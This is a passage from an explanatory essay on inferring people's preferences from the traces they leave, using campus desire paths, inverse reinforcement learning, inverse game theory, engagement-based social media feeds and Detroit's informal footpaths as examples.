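*Calibrating demand models versus adjusting OD matrices with traffic counts* (Li, Chen and Jin, November 2026) shows how misleading a good fit can be. Li, Chen and Jin invented travellers for road networks based on eastern Massachusetts and Chicago, so they knew the true trips. They tried to recover those trips from simulated traffic counts. One method adjusted the number of trips between each pair of places separately, which meant adjusting 149,382 numbers for Chicago. Another adjusted only five numbers in a formula that predicts trips from population, other facts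 about each area and travel time. A third method fell between the two.

Adjusting every pair fit the counts most closely in 65 of 66 conditions, but recovered the true trips least accurately in 45 of them. When the simulated travellers followed the five-number formula and counters covered a tenth of the roads, the formula's overlap with the true trips was 0.96 for Massachusetts and 0.98 for Chicago, where 1 is a perfect match. Adjusting every pair scored 0.84 and 0.83.

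That test favours the formula, because the travellers followed it. Li and colleagues also tried travellers with two purposes, each with its own favourite destinations, and the formula still did better, but by a smaller margin. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when people from different areas chose destinations or made trips according to different rules. A strong assumption therefore helps if it is roughly true, but the counts used for fitting are a poor way to check that. Li and colleagues recommend independent evidence about where trips begin and end. The short survey at the north end would provide some.

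### Sorting people by what they want

Even a perfect trip table doesn't show whether people on the same trip want the same thing. Suppose half the people who walk from the hall to the library are in a hurry and cross the grass on 88 percent of their trips. The other half care about the turf and cross on 10 percent. The two groups have strong preferences in opposite directions, but together they cross on 49 percent of trips. They would wear the same strip into the grass if every person crossed 49 percent of the time, so the planner would wrongly conclude that people hardly mind which way they go.

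Records that link trips by the same person can show whether a population is mixed or uniform. Over two trips, 39 percent of people in the mixed population would cross the grass both times, compared with 24 percent in the uniform one.

#### Clustering by reward

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, used such records to sort behaviour by the reward function that best explains it. The observer chooses a number of groups, K, and the algorithm gives each one a random reward function to start with. It then estimates the probability that each record belongs to group j:

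z(j) = ρ(j) × P(record | θ(j)) / Σ ρ(k) × P(record | θ(k))

Here ρ(j) is the estimated share of records that come from group j, θ(j) is that group's reward weights, and the sum runs over all K groups. Next, the algorithm uses inverse reinforcement learning to re-estimate each group's weights, counting each record in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. It also updates the shares, then repeats both steps.

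Suppose one person's record shows two trips across the grass and one around it. A hurried walker would produce that sequence with probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.093, and a careful walker with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.009. If the two groups are the same size, there is a 91 percent chance that this person is a hurried walker.

A group here is a set of records that share an aim, so one person's records may belong to several groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues give the example of a driver who drives carefully to the store one day and rushes to a meeting on another. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows the aim to change during a single journey, as when a student sets off for the library and turns off to get coffee. Detecting such a change requires a record of every step, because on worn grass her one bent path might look like two straight paths made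 by different people.

Choosing K in advance is awkward when the number of groups is part of what the planner wants to know. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by grouping journeys that look alike before inferring a reward for each group. In simulated tests, their method sorted journeys and learned rewards better than an established method that needs K, which they tried with K set to 3, 6 and 12.

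People can still move in similar ways for different reasons. A student who crosses to save time and one who crosses to avoid a noisy road may take exactly the same steps, so grouping them by movement won't separate them. The method of Mone and colleagues also needs a separate record of each whole journey.

#### Comparisons instead of journeys

Some methods start from stated choices between two options. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider choices made by people from several groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. Fitting one reward function to all the choices can favour the majority and treat the minority's choices as noise.

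Their algorithm keeps a pool of candidate reward functions and goes through the answers in random order. For each answer, it discards the candidates that disagree, unless all the remaining ones do, in which case it skips the answer. The order affects which candidates survive. If "keep the turf" comes before "pave the strip", a reward function that suits the residents will tend to survive, while the opposite order favours one that suits the students. After many rounds, the pool should contain reward functions close to each group's wishes.

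Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues proved that, if people answer without error, the best policy for each group is among the policies this kind of search is meant to find. But the search may also return reward functions that fit a consistent set of answers and match nobody's actual preferences. The method also needs many comparisons, so a planner would have to ask people questions, though this would let her include the wheelchair users.

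#### Crowds seen only as counts

Other models are designed for data that doesn't track individuals. *Gaussian Approximation of Collective Graphical Models* (2014) describes a way to use counts of many people or animals to learn how one behaves. The researcher models a single individual, imagines a population of independent copies, and calculates how probable the observed counts would be. *Collective Diffusion Over Networks* (2013) applies related ideas to bird numbers, infections, and vehicles entering or leaving a junction.

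These models come closest to the planner's situation, but they still need more than one final state, typically counts from several places or times. A planner could adapt them to a mixed population by giving each imagined person a hidden type, such as "hurried" or "careful". But the two populations that cross on 49 percent of trips would then produce the same expected counts. The assumption that walkers act independently is also doubtful wherever they follow one another's marks.

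*Learning Collective Dynamics with Differentiable Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes a model that learns to represent a range of people from aggregate counts. Accurate predictions of future counts would make such a model useful for planning, but they would not prove that it had learned the right mix of people, for the same reason that Li and colleagues' best-fitting tables were often the worst.

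#### Wishes that everyone shares

Shah and colleagues end their paper on Alice's room with a suggestion for places that several people have shaped. They propose splitting each person's reward in two:

θ(person) = θ(frame) + θ(task)

The frame contains conditions that everyone wants to keep, such as unbroken vases, while the task is what a particular person is trying to do, such as reach the black door. By separating the two, a robot could respect the frame while following its own instructions, without copying anyone's task. Separating them might also weaken the single-person version's bias toward the status quo.

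On the campus, if students, residents and gardeners all have reasons to cut through a flower bed and none of them do, the planner has good evidence that protecting flower beds belongs in the frame. Keeping the grass intact belongs to the residents' task, because the residents want it and the students don't much care.

But nobody tested the idea in that paper, and a final state alone does not determine how to split reward between the frame and the tasks. Adding a dislike of trampled flowers to the frame and subtracting it from every task leaves everyone's total reward, and therefore their behaviour, unchanged. An observer needs a rule for making the split, for example that anything all the groups want goes into the frame. She also needs evidence about people with different tasks, and has to check that each had a chance to do the damage. The wheelchair users never had that chance on the lawn.

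### When people undo each other's work

Aims are especially hard to recover when one group removes another's traces. Suppose the residents put a fence across the strip, the students take it down after about one day, and the residents take about seven days to replace it. If this keeps happening, the fence is up about an eighth of the time, so a planner who visits once will probably find the strip open and see no sign that the residents object.

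What she sees depends on how fast each side acts, which may have little to do with how many people support it. Three students with bolt cutters can outpace 300 residents who need a committee's approval for every new fence. Visiting every day would give her a better estimate of how often the strip is open. But if she applied the method from Alice's room and treated the whole sequence as one person's work, she would conclude that this person can't decide whether they want a fence.

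When editors revert each other's changes to a web page, the current text shows only who edited last or whose version an administrator locked. The revision history is much better evidence because it shows that there was a dispute and which accounts took part. It still doesn't measure how much each side cares, because editors with more free time can make more reverts.

Conflict is hard to interpret even for someone who watches it happen. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested people and several computer models on 100 animations of two simple shapes pursuing goals, sometimes together and sometimes against each other. When the shapes' goals were to move the same object to different places, people identified a shape's goal 76 percent of the time. The best model, which simulates planning and physical forces, did so 59 percent of the time,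 although it recognised the relationship as adversarial in 91 percent of cases.

In such a tug-of-war, both shapes stay attached to one object and move with it, much as two helpers would. A neural network that relied on movement patterns often mistook the shapes for collaborators, and it never classified their relationship correctly in these scenes. Both the people and the models had seen the whole struggle, and someone who saw only where the object ended up would have much less evidence.

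### Inferring aims from a game

Inverse game theory deals with people who respond to one another. It usually assumes an equilibrium, in which no one could do better by changing only their own behaviour. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's central question as which utility functions could have produced the observed equilibrium behaviour.

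Suppose the residents replace the fence with a volunteer who guards the strip on some days. A student who crosses saves two minutes if the strip is unguarded, but loses eight if the volunteer is there and sends her back. For the residents, guarding takes one unit of effort, and an unguarded crossing does four units of damage.

Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the residents always guarded, students would stop trying to cross, and then guarding would be a waste of effort. In equilibrium, both sides vary. The students keep varying only if trying to cross and going round are equally good on average:

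(1 − p) × 2 = p × 8

This makes p, the share of days with a guard, 20 percent. The residents keep varying only if the damage they expect to prevent equals the effort:

q × 4 = 1

So q, the share of trips on which a student tries to cross, is 25 percent. This figure depends only on the residents' costs and benefits. If the shortcut saved four minutes instead of two, students would still try it on 25 percent of trips, but the residents would guard it a third of the time. Successful crossings would fall from 20 percent of trips to about 17 percent. The path would show less wear even though the students wanted it more, and someone who modeled the wear as the work of a single walker would wrongly infer that they wanted it less.

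This reversal depends on both sides having settled into equilibrium, and real students may not vary their routes that precisely. If the volunteers kept a fixed schedule, a more useful shortcut would probably show more wear. But the example shows why a planner should check whether anyone has been trying to stop the walkers before treating a faint path as a sign of weak demand.

#### Many games, one pattern of play

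Several different sets of preferences can usually explain the same equilibrium behaviour. In the example, the planner can learn from the students' behaviour only that damage matters four times as much to the residents as effort. The values could be 4 and 1, or 40 and 10, so the planner can't tell whether the residents care a little or a great deal. As Barbara and colleagues note, payoffs of zero fit any equilibrium, because people who don't care about the outcome have no reason to change what they do.

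They therefore try to recover every set of payoffs that fits, instead of picking one. Someone with more information can narrow the possibilities later. Their method uses observations of many rounds of a two-player game, but it can still fail if play is in exact equilibrium. In that case, people who never climb a fence must find climbing no better than what they do instead. If they climb it even once in ten thousand days, they must find it exactly as good. These are very different conclusions about what people want, and no fixed number of observations can always separate "never" from "very rarely".

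Barbara and colleagues show that the problem is solvable if people use each of their chosen actions at least a certain share of the time, or if the observer accepts approximate equilibria. Halving the permitted error then takes roughly four times as many observations. A fence that is up on the day of a visit provides a single observation of one side's behavior.

Other recent work narrows the answer with stronger assumptions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) looks for all the rewards that fit noisy play between two opponents when one side's gain is always the other's loss. That assumption doesn't fit the students and residents, who might both be happy with a path round the edge of the lawn. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, allow for play that is slightly out of equilibrium. They look for utilities that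 minimise the sum of what each player could have gained by changing only their own action. In simulated competition between firms, their method stayed accurate when observations were noisy and inconsistent, while earlier methods gave useless estimates.

A planner might not need the exact rewards if she can predict how people would respond to a change. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) pursues this goal by looking for rewards under which one player would respond to another's strategy much as the real player does. Even such rewards can be impossible to find when the evidence covers only one fixed pair of strategies. For example, watching how students respond to a guard who is there one day in five may not show what they would do if the gate were locked.

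A changed layout can also have several equilibria. Barbara and colleagues cite Freihaut and Ramponi's warning that an equilibrium computed from slightly wrong payoffs may perform arbitrarily badly in the real situation. An equilibrium may also be something nobody wanted, as with some patterns of residential segregation.

#### Watching the same people in different company

A resident who lays new turf over the strip may love grass, or may simply enjoy annoying students. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent this by adding a share of other people's rewards to each person's own. For two people:

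R = own reward + λ × the other person's reward

A positive λ means goodwill, a negative one means spite, and zero means indifference. Suppose the new turf leaves a student 4 units worse off. A resident who gains 2 units from the grass and has a λ of 0 gets a total of 2. A resident who gains nothing from the grass and has a λ of −0.5 also gets 2, because −0.5 × −4 = 2. The two will behave identically on this lawn, but only the first will lay new turf on a lawn that no student uses.

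Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that an observer who sees each person in two sufficiently different groups can recover everyone's own rewards, apart from a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Their proof assumes that people know one another's wishes and play a noisy form of equilibrium, and that a person's λ is the same whoever the others are. The last assumption is questionable on a campus, where a resident may be kind to neighbours and spiteful only towards students. The observer also has to know who did what in each group, so the planner would need to find out who laid the turf and whether they look after grass anywhere else.

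## Recognising results that people did not want

A planner may know who left a trace and what each person wanted, but not whether any of them like the result. Shah and colleagues assume that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want". This is reasonable for the intact vase, because Alice could easily walk round it, probably did so on purpose, and was alone in the room. The assumption is much weaker where people had few options, acted on impulses they regret, or got in one another's way.

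### Walking because there is no bus

A worn path runs along the verge of the main road outside the campus. Cleaners who live two miles away made it by walking to work, because the road has no pavement and no bus. A planner who read it in the same way as the students' strip would wrongly conclude that the cleaners like the route, and might put a bench halfway along.

Suppose the cleaners walk to work on 90 of every 100 working days. If the planner believes they took a bus on the other ten, the Boltzmann formula puts walking ahead of the bus by ln(90/10), or about 2.2 units of reward. But if there is no bus and the cleaners stayed at home on those days, the 2.2 units measure how much they prefer walking to work over losing a day's pay. They might still much prefer a bus to walking.

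*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when an observer is wrong about the options a person had. In its opening example, a shopper buys the more expensive of two packets of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she compared both packets infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Overlooking an option therefore has the same effect on the inference as not having it. If nobody had heard of a bus, the planner would be misled just as if the bus did not exist.

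Freedman and colleagues used four small simulated grids containing lava to measure how much a robot loses by assuming the wrong list of options. A simulated person picked the best route from one list, and the robot inferred the person's aims while assuming a different list. The loss was the gap between its performance and that of a robot that knew the right list. The median loss was zero, so the mistake often didn't matter. When the robot's list contained all the person's options plus a better one that the person didn't have, the average loss was 0.23. When the robot's list also left out some of the person's options, the average rose to 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7.

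The large losses arise because the person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person disliked both lava and long journeys but had only bad routes to choose from. The robot's list also included shorter routes with less lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected these, and inferred that the person wanted as much lava and as long a journey as possible.

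The planner could make the same mistake about the cleaners. If her list of options is the verge, a bus and a pavement, walking on the verge is the worst of the three, and she will infer that they like long walks beside traffic. Adding "stay at home and lose a day's pay" gives her another explanation, that they walk to avoid losing the pay. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list for this reason, but they mostly drew their lists at random, so their averages don't show how often real observers go wrong. Finding out whether there was a bus is even better than using a long list.

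Traces can show what people preferred only among the states they could have brought about. A cleaner can wear a path by walking, but she can't lay a pavement, so the absence of a pavement is no evidence that she doesn't want one.

#### Liking what is available

The planner could ask the cleaners whether they mind the walk, and some might say they don't. The social theorist Jon Elster examined this kind of answer in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called a preference adaptive if it has adjusted to what is available without the person intending or noticing it.

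The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection to judging how well people are doing by how satisfied they are. People who have long lived in poverty or subjection may learn to take pleasure in small comforts and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. A government that used satisfaction to decide whom to help would therefore do the least for people who had entirely given up hope of a better life.

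Some psychological evidence supports this kind of adjustment. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. A cleaner who has walked for ten years and never thought much about buses may sincerely prefer walking.

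But if the planner sets that answer aside, she puts her own view of the cleaner's life in place of the cleaner's, which is the usual complaint against paternalism. Nearly everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available, and learning to like what one has can be sensible. Some of the cleaners may enjoy the walk. Economists and philosophers have proposed ways to correct preferences for bias or missing information, but Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that each correction needs an outside judgement, such as what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice.

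The planner can avoid much of this dispute by adding an option without taking one away. If a cleaner tries a new bus and then goes back to walking, there is little reason left to call her preference for walking adaptive. The planner still has to use judgement, because a trial bus costs money and she must decide whose contentment is worth testing.

### Clicks that people regret

People can also act against their own considered wishes even when they have good options. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would move it.

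They model the user of an online platform as having an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and the user then carries on automatically. Otherwise the considered side decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest survives with probability q. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere, worth W. If the user visits the platform at all, the expected number of items is

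1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected net benefit, as the considered side judges it, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items that the user wanted and the second covers those that came afterwards because the user couldn't stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average. As p rises, the results are:

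| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user expects a bad visit and stays away. If a platform raised p step by step, visits would get longer until the user suddenly quit, and the longest visits would be worth nothing to the user.

The platform can't detect the problem from visit length alone. A visit of nine items could come from the third row, with a net benefit of 6, or from content with no moreishness that holds the user's real interest for longer, with a net benefit of 18. The platform in this model aims to make users happy, not to exploit them, but it goes wrong because it treats what they do as what they want.

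Moreishness isn't always bad in the model, because the content that is hardest to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Engagement can mislead even when people have perfect self-control, because a long series of instructional videos can hold them longer than one short video that answers their question. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. The model doesn't measure how often clicks mislead.

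#### Comparing a feed with what its users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

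Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, however, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The algorithm therefore increased use while selecting political tweets that people said they wanted less than the recent ones.

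The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more often hostile towards the other political side (by 0.24). Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading these tweets than after reading the recent ones.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers about what they wanted to read, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Tweets that people say they want may therefore be more pleasant for them to read without being better for public debate. A pool of 20 tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, is also a poor guide to what a platform could offer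 by choosing from millions.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered a single moment. They may also have answered the survey as they thought they should. Still, the results support the moderate conclusion that engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted from the feed as a whole, but a bad guide to what political posts they wanted.

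Some kinds of engagement seem to be worse evidence of what people want than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that expressed values they shared (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts conflicted slightly with their values (correlation −0.15).

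In a study by Epstein and colleagues, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well. Replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people often reply to object. The study did not test this explanation directly, and it had only 961 acts of engagement, few of them replies. X has reportedly given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring its author more posts like the one that prompted it. Footprints on grass can mislead in the same way, because a resident who walks out to shout at the students leaves them too.

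### Outcomes that nobody aimed at

A group can also produce a result that every member dislikes, even if each person has good options and no regrets about their own choice. The best-known example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. In one version, two kinds of coin sit on a board with some empty squares, and a coin is moved if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even when the required share is only about a third, the board usually ends up with large patches of a single kind.

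Schelling also studied "tipping", where one person's departure gives the next a reason to leave. Suppose 100 chemists and 100 historians eat lunch on two lawns, with 50 from each department on each lawn. They all like an even mixture best, but will accept any mixture in which their own department makes up at least 40 percent of the people on their lawn. Then 20 historians leave the east lawn for the shade of the west lawn.

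1. The east lawn now has 50 chemists and 30 historians. The historians make up 37.5 percent, so all 30 leave for the west lawn.
2. The west lawn now has 50 chemists and 100 historians. The chemists make up 33 percent, so all 50 leave for the east lawn.
3. The east lawn has 100 chemists, the west lawn has 100 historians, and nobody who went back alone would find more than one person from their own department.

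If 16 historians had moved on the hot day instead of 20, the remaining historians would have made up just over 40 percent of the people on the east lawn, and no one else would have moved.

Suppose an observer finds only the litter, with each department's paper cups on a separate lawn. A random division of 200 people into two equal groups would separate the departments completely less than once in 10⁵⁸ attempts. An observer who assumed that one person had arranged the litter would be almost certain that this person wanted the departments apart, by the same reasoning that made a house of cards such strong evidence about Alice. A value-learning system might then direct new historians to the west lawn, or a planner might plant a hedge between the lawns. Either action would entrench an arrangement that all 200 people like less than the one they had in the morning.

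We can't infer from the litter that their preferences were mild, either, because people who strongly disliked the other department would have left the same cups in the same places. Real neighbourhoods have also separated for reasons outside the model, such as laws and lenders that kept people out, so we shouldn't assume that mild preferences explain the separation in any particular city.

#### A lawn that everyone wears out

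Shared resources produce a different kind of unwanted result. Suppose, for this example only, that the 600 students who cross the campus lawn also care about its condition. Crossing saves each student two minutes a day, worth 2 units. Each student who crosses also makes the lawn a little muddier, which is a loss of 0.005 units for each of the 600 students.

A student who crosses gains 2 units and loses only 0.005 from the mud she adds, so she does better by crossing, whatever the others do. But when all 600 cross, each of them gains 2 units and loses 600 × 0.005, or 3. Everyone ends up 1 unit worse off than if nobody had crossed. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons.

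An observer who assumed that one walker had made the bare strip would infer that she saw the mud coming and crossed anyway, so the shortcut must be worth more to her than the 3 units of mud. It is actually worth 2, so a single walker who bore all the mud herself would have kept off the grass. The observer might then build similar shortcuts across other lawns, and the students would use them and be worse off again.

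A fresh start would help in the lunch example, because an even mixture lasts until something disturbs it. In that respect the lunch example resembles lock-in. New turf would not fix the muddy lawn, because every student would still have the same reason to cross and would wear it out again. The students would need a rule, a fence or an agreement.

### Aims or mistakes

Inverse game theory can allow for people getting in one another's way, but it still assumes that they choose reasonably well. Every method of inferring wishes from behaviour needs some assumption about how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could learn this from behaviour too.

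One model splits a person into a reward function R, which contains her aims, and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns those aims into actions. Her behaviour is p(R). Even if an observer already knew exactly what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour, given a suitable planner.

A student who crosses the grass every day could be

- someone who wants to save time and chooses well
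- someone who wants to waste time and chooses as badly as possible
- someone who wants nothing and crosses regardless.

All three will do the same thing tomorrow. Watching the student in more places doesn't help, because the second and third explanations can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

Explaining a person's choices by their aims is about as simple as explaining them by the exact opposite aims. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the decision procedure and the reward function together. A programmer can turn the first explanation into the second with a few extra symbols, which reverse the sign of the reward and make the procedure pick the worst option instead of the best.

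The explanation in which the student wants nothing is among the simplest, because it consists of a description of her behaviour and an empty list of aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting examples, that a realistic account of a person has to be longer, since it must say how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language. The result about opposite aims doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify what a person wants.

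People can still learn what others want, despite this result. They judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which aims are reasonable and which behaviour is sensible. An observer has to get these from somewhere other than the behaviour. One such assumption is that students don't usually try to waste time. A planner would never think to write down something so obvious, but a value-learning system might need it to be specified.

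#### What an added assumption can do

The observer can make progress by assuming which mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs and temptation. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

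In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as random error. The model of Evans and colleagues accounts for the person's route and the possibility that passing close to the doughnut shop was too tempting. It gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

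That is only a little better than even, but the standard model inferred the opposite preference. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people similar routes, after earlier episodes that suggested the walker liked the café. The participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Their agreement with the model is evidence that people share one of its assumptions, but not that the assumption is true of any particular walker.

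Asking people what they want can also help, but it brings in its own assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a person's considered view as their real preference, and Milli and colleagues give weight to what people say about a tweet after reflection. Most people would probably agree with both choices, but click data can't justify them, however much of it there is. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the numbers were equivalent.

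### Checking whether people want the result

The most direct check on a constraint is to lift it for a while. The planner could run a bus past the cleaners' homes for two months, publicise it, and count who still walks. If 90 of every 100 trips are now by bus and ten are on foot, the bus is better than walking by about 2.2 units, the same size as her first estimate but in the opposite direction. Two months gives people time to hear about the bus and get used to it, so their answers at the end will be based on experience of both walking and taking the bus.

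A website can do this more easily. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. The toxic posts in the engagement-based feed were therefore poor evidence that people needed such posts to enjoy the platform. The researchers also surveyed participants every week, which was important because, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a change in behaviour alone would not show what people valued.

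Survey responses are much scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to find out where clicks can be trusted. A platform can ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then starts to fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The platform can also ask how long people had wanted to stay. In the numerical example, people wanted five items, so an average visit of nine would indicate four items of regretted use. A platform shouldn't aim to reduce that figure to zero, since people who quit in disgust have no regretted use either.

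The planner can ask the students similar questions about the lawn, preferably some hours after they crossed it and with more than one wording. If the answers change with the wording, she should treat them as weak evidence.

Asking people only about their own choices would still miss the problem with the muddy lawn. A student could truthfully say that she will cross tomorrow, that she doesn't regret crossing today, and that she would gladly keep off if everybody else had to as well. Only the third answer shows that the strip is unwanted. For lunch seating, the planner should likewise ask people which mixture they would choose for both lawns, because a chemist asked only where she wants to sit tomorrow will name the lawn with the other chemists.

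Edelman and colleagues describe a larger version of this problem in education. Political pressure to focus on test scores narrows the options that parents and voters consider. They then debate how to raise scores, and may never discuss a shared wish for creative or well-rounded citizens. A survey that asked parents to choose among the existing schools would miss that wish too, so it should also ask what they would want if they could change all the schools together.

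Students may also vote for a rule they do not intend to follow, or misjudge how much they would miss the shortcut. The planner could close the lawn to everyone for two weeks, let the grass recover a little, and then ask the students whether to reopen it. If they choose to reopen it, knowing that they will all cross and how muddy it will get, their choice is much better evidence that they want the strip than the bare earth was.

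## Finding people who leave few or no traces

The planner knew to ask the students about the lawn because they had worn a strip across it. Nothing on the ground would have led her to the residents or the wheelchair users.

Suppose she also finds a much fainter line, running from the hall to a laundry at the edge of the lawn. It could be faint for any of four reasons:

- Few people use the laundry. Some stepping stones would serve them.
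- Many people use it, but most hardly mind walking round. She can leave the lawn as it is.
- Many people cross, but the turf there is tough and shows little wear. She should count them and plan for a busy route.
- Many people would like to cross, but somebody keeps the laundry gate locked. She should find out who locks it and why.

The trace-leaving rate is the probability that a person with a given wish leaves a mark an observer can detect. Tough turf lowers this rate. The residents also have a low rate, because the grass they flatten soon springs back. The wheelchair users can't cross grass, so their rate is zero.

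A planner who mistakes exclusion for weak demand will tend to repeat the mistake. If there is no paved route from the bus stop to the library, wheelchair users leave no sign that they want to go there, and their absence then looks like a reason not to pave one.

### Detroit's footpaths

These reasons are hard to tell apart in the field. *Detroit's lines of desire* (Foster and Newell, 2019) maps the footpaths whose meaning Newell and Donna Givens later disputed. There are more than 5,680 of them, with a total length of over 150 miles. The study combined satellite images from Google Earth with site visits, an analysis of the path network, and interviews with residents. In one neighbourhood, students took a marked-up aerial photograph, drove around the block several times and recorded each site's characteristics for a database.

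Many of Detroit's unofficial paths were in the neighbourhoods with the most poverty, the most minority residents and the largest share of vacant land, according to the University of Michigan's *Visible from outer space, Detroit’s unofficial pathways could play important role* (2019). In WGLT's *What Manmade Footpaths Can Tell Us About A City* (2019), Foster described the Lower Eastside as an area with infrequent buses and cracked or missing sidewalks. Illinois State University reported that more than a quarter of the people there had no vehicle. Many walkers therefore probably used the paths because they had no better way to travel. Ramsden, in *Desire Lines, Detroit and Walking from one thing to another*, also argues that Detroit's paths come from necessity.

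But vacant land also makes walking more visible. A neighbourhood with a house on every lot and a good sidewalk will have no paths, even if it has as many walkers as a neighbourhood with empty lots. So researchers can't tell from the number of paths which neighbourhoods have the most walkers, and the link between paths and poverty may partly reflect where the empty lots are.

Between 2010 and 2016, the total length of paths on the Lower Eastside fell by 70 percent. According to the university's release, 758 paths disappeared and 99 new ones appeared, and almost half of the lost paths had been on public land. Bridge Michigan also reported a 13 percent decline for the whole city. That figure may not come from a second citywide survey, since 758 is 13 percent of 5,680, and WGLT reported that the researchers tracked only a portion of the paths over time. If there was no such survey, other neighbourhoods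 may have lost paths that nobody counted.

A path can disappear because its walkers moved away, found a better route or could no longer get through. Foster and Newell found that the losses were associated with changes in land ownership, land management and population. On the east side, the city sold about 2,000 vacant lots to a developer for a tree farm, which removed some paths, and new fences closed others. Candace McGlown told Bridge Michigan that weeds had made a path to a corner store unusable. The city also began mowing its vacant lots four times a year instead of once. This may have erased some paths without stopping people from crossing the lots, because they can walk anywhere on short grass and their footsteps spread out.

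The 70 percent loss does not measure how much less people wanted to walk. A family that moved away no longer needs its old path, but someone forced by a fence to walk in the road may need their old path as much as ever.

There seems to be no published map of the paths after 2016. In 2017 the city began a $317 million programme of street and sidewalk repairs, and it had replaced about 230 miles of sidewalk when Bridge Michigan reported on the study. If a new map showed that paths near the new sidewalks had faded while similar paths elsewhere survived, this would be good evidence that people had been crossing the lots because they lacked a decent sidewalk.

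The map is good evidence of where some residents crossed open land on foot in 2010, but it leaves out those who stayed away. The school district, worried about children walking past vacant lots and buildings, started a programme in 2011 that recommended other routes. Children who followed this advice still had to get to school but left no paths, and people who couldn't manage rough ground left none either.

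### Who records their journeys

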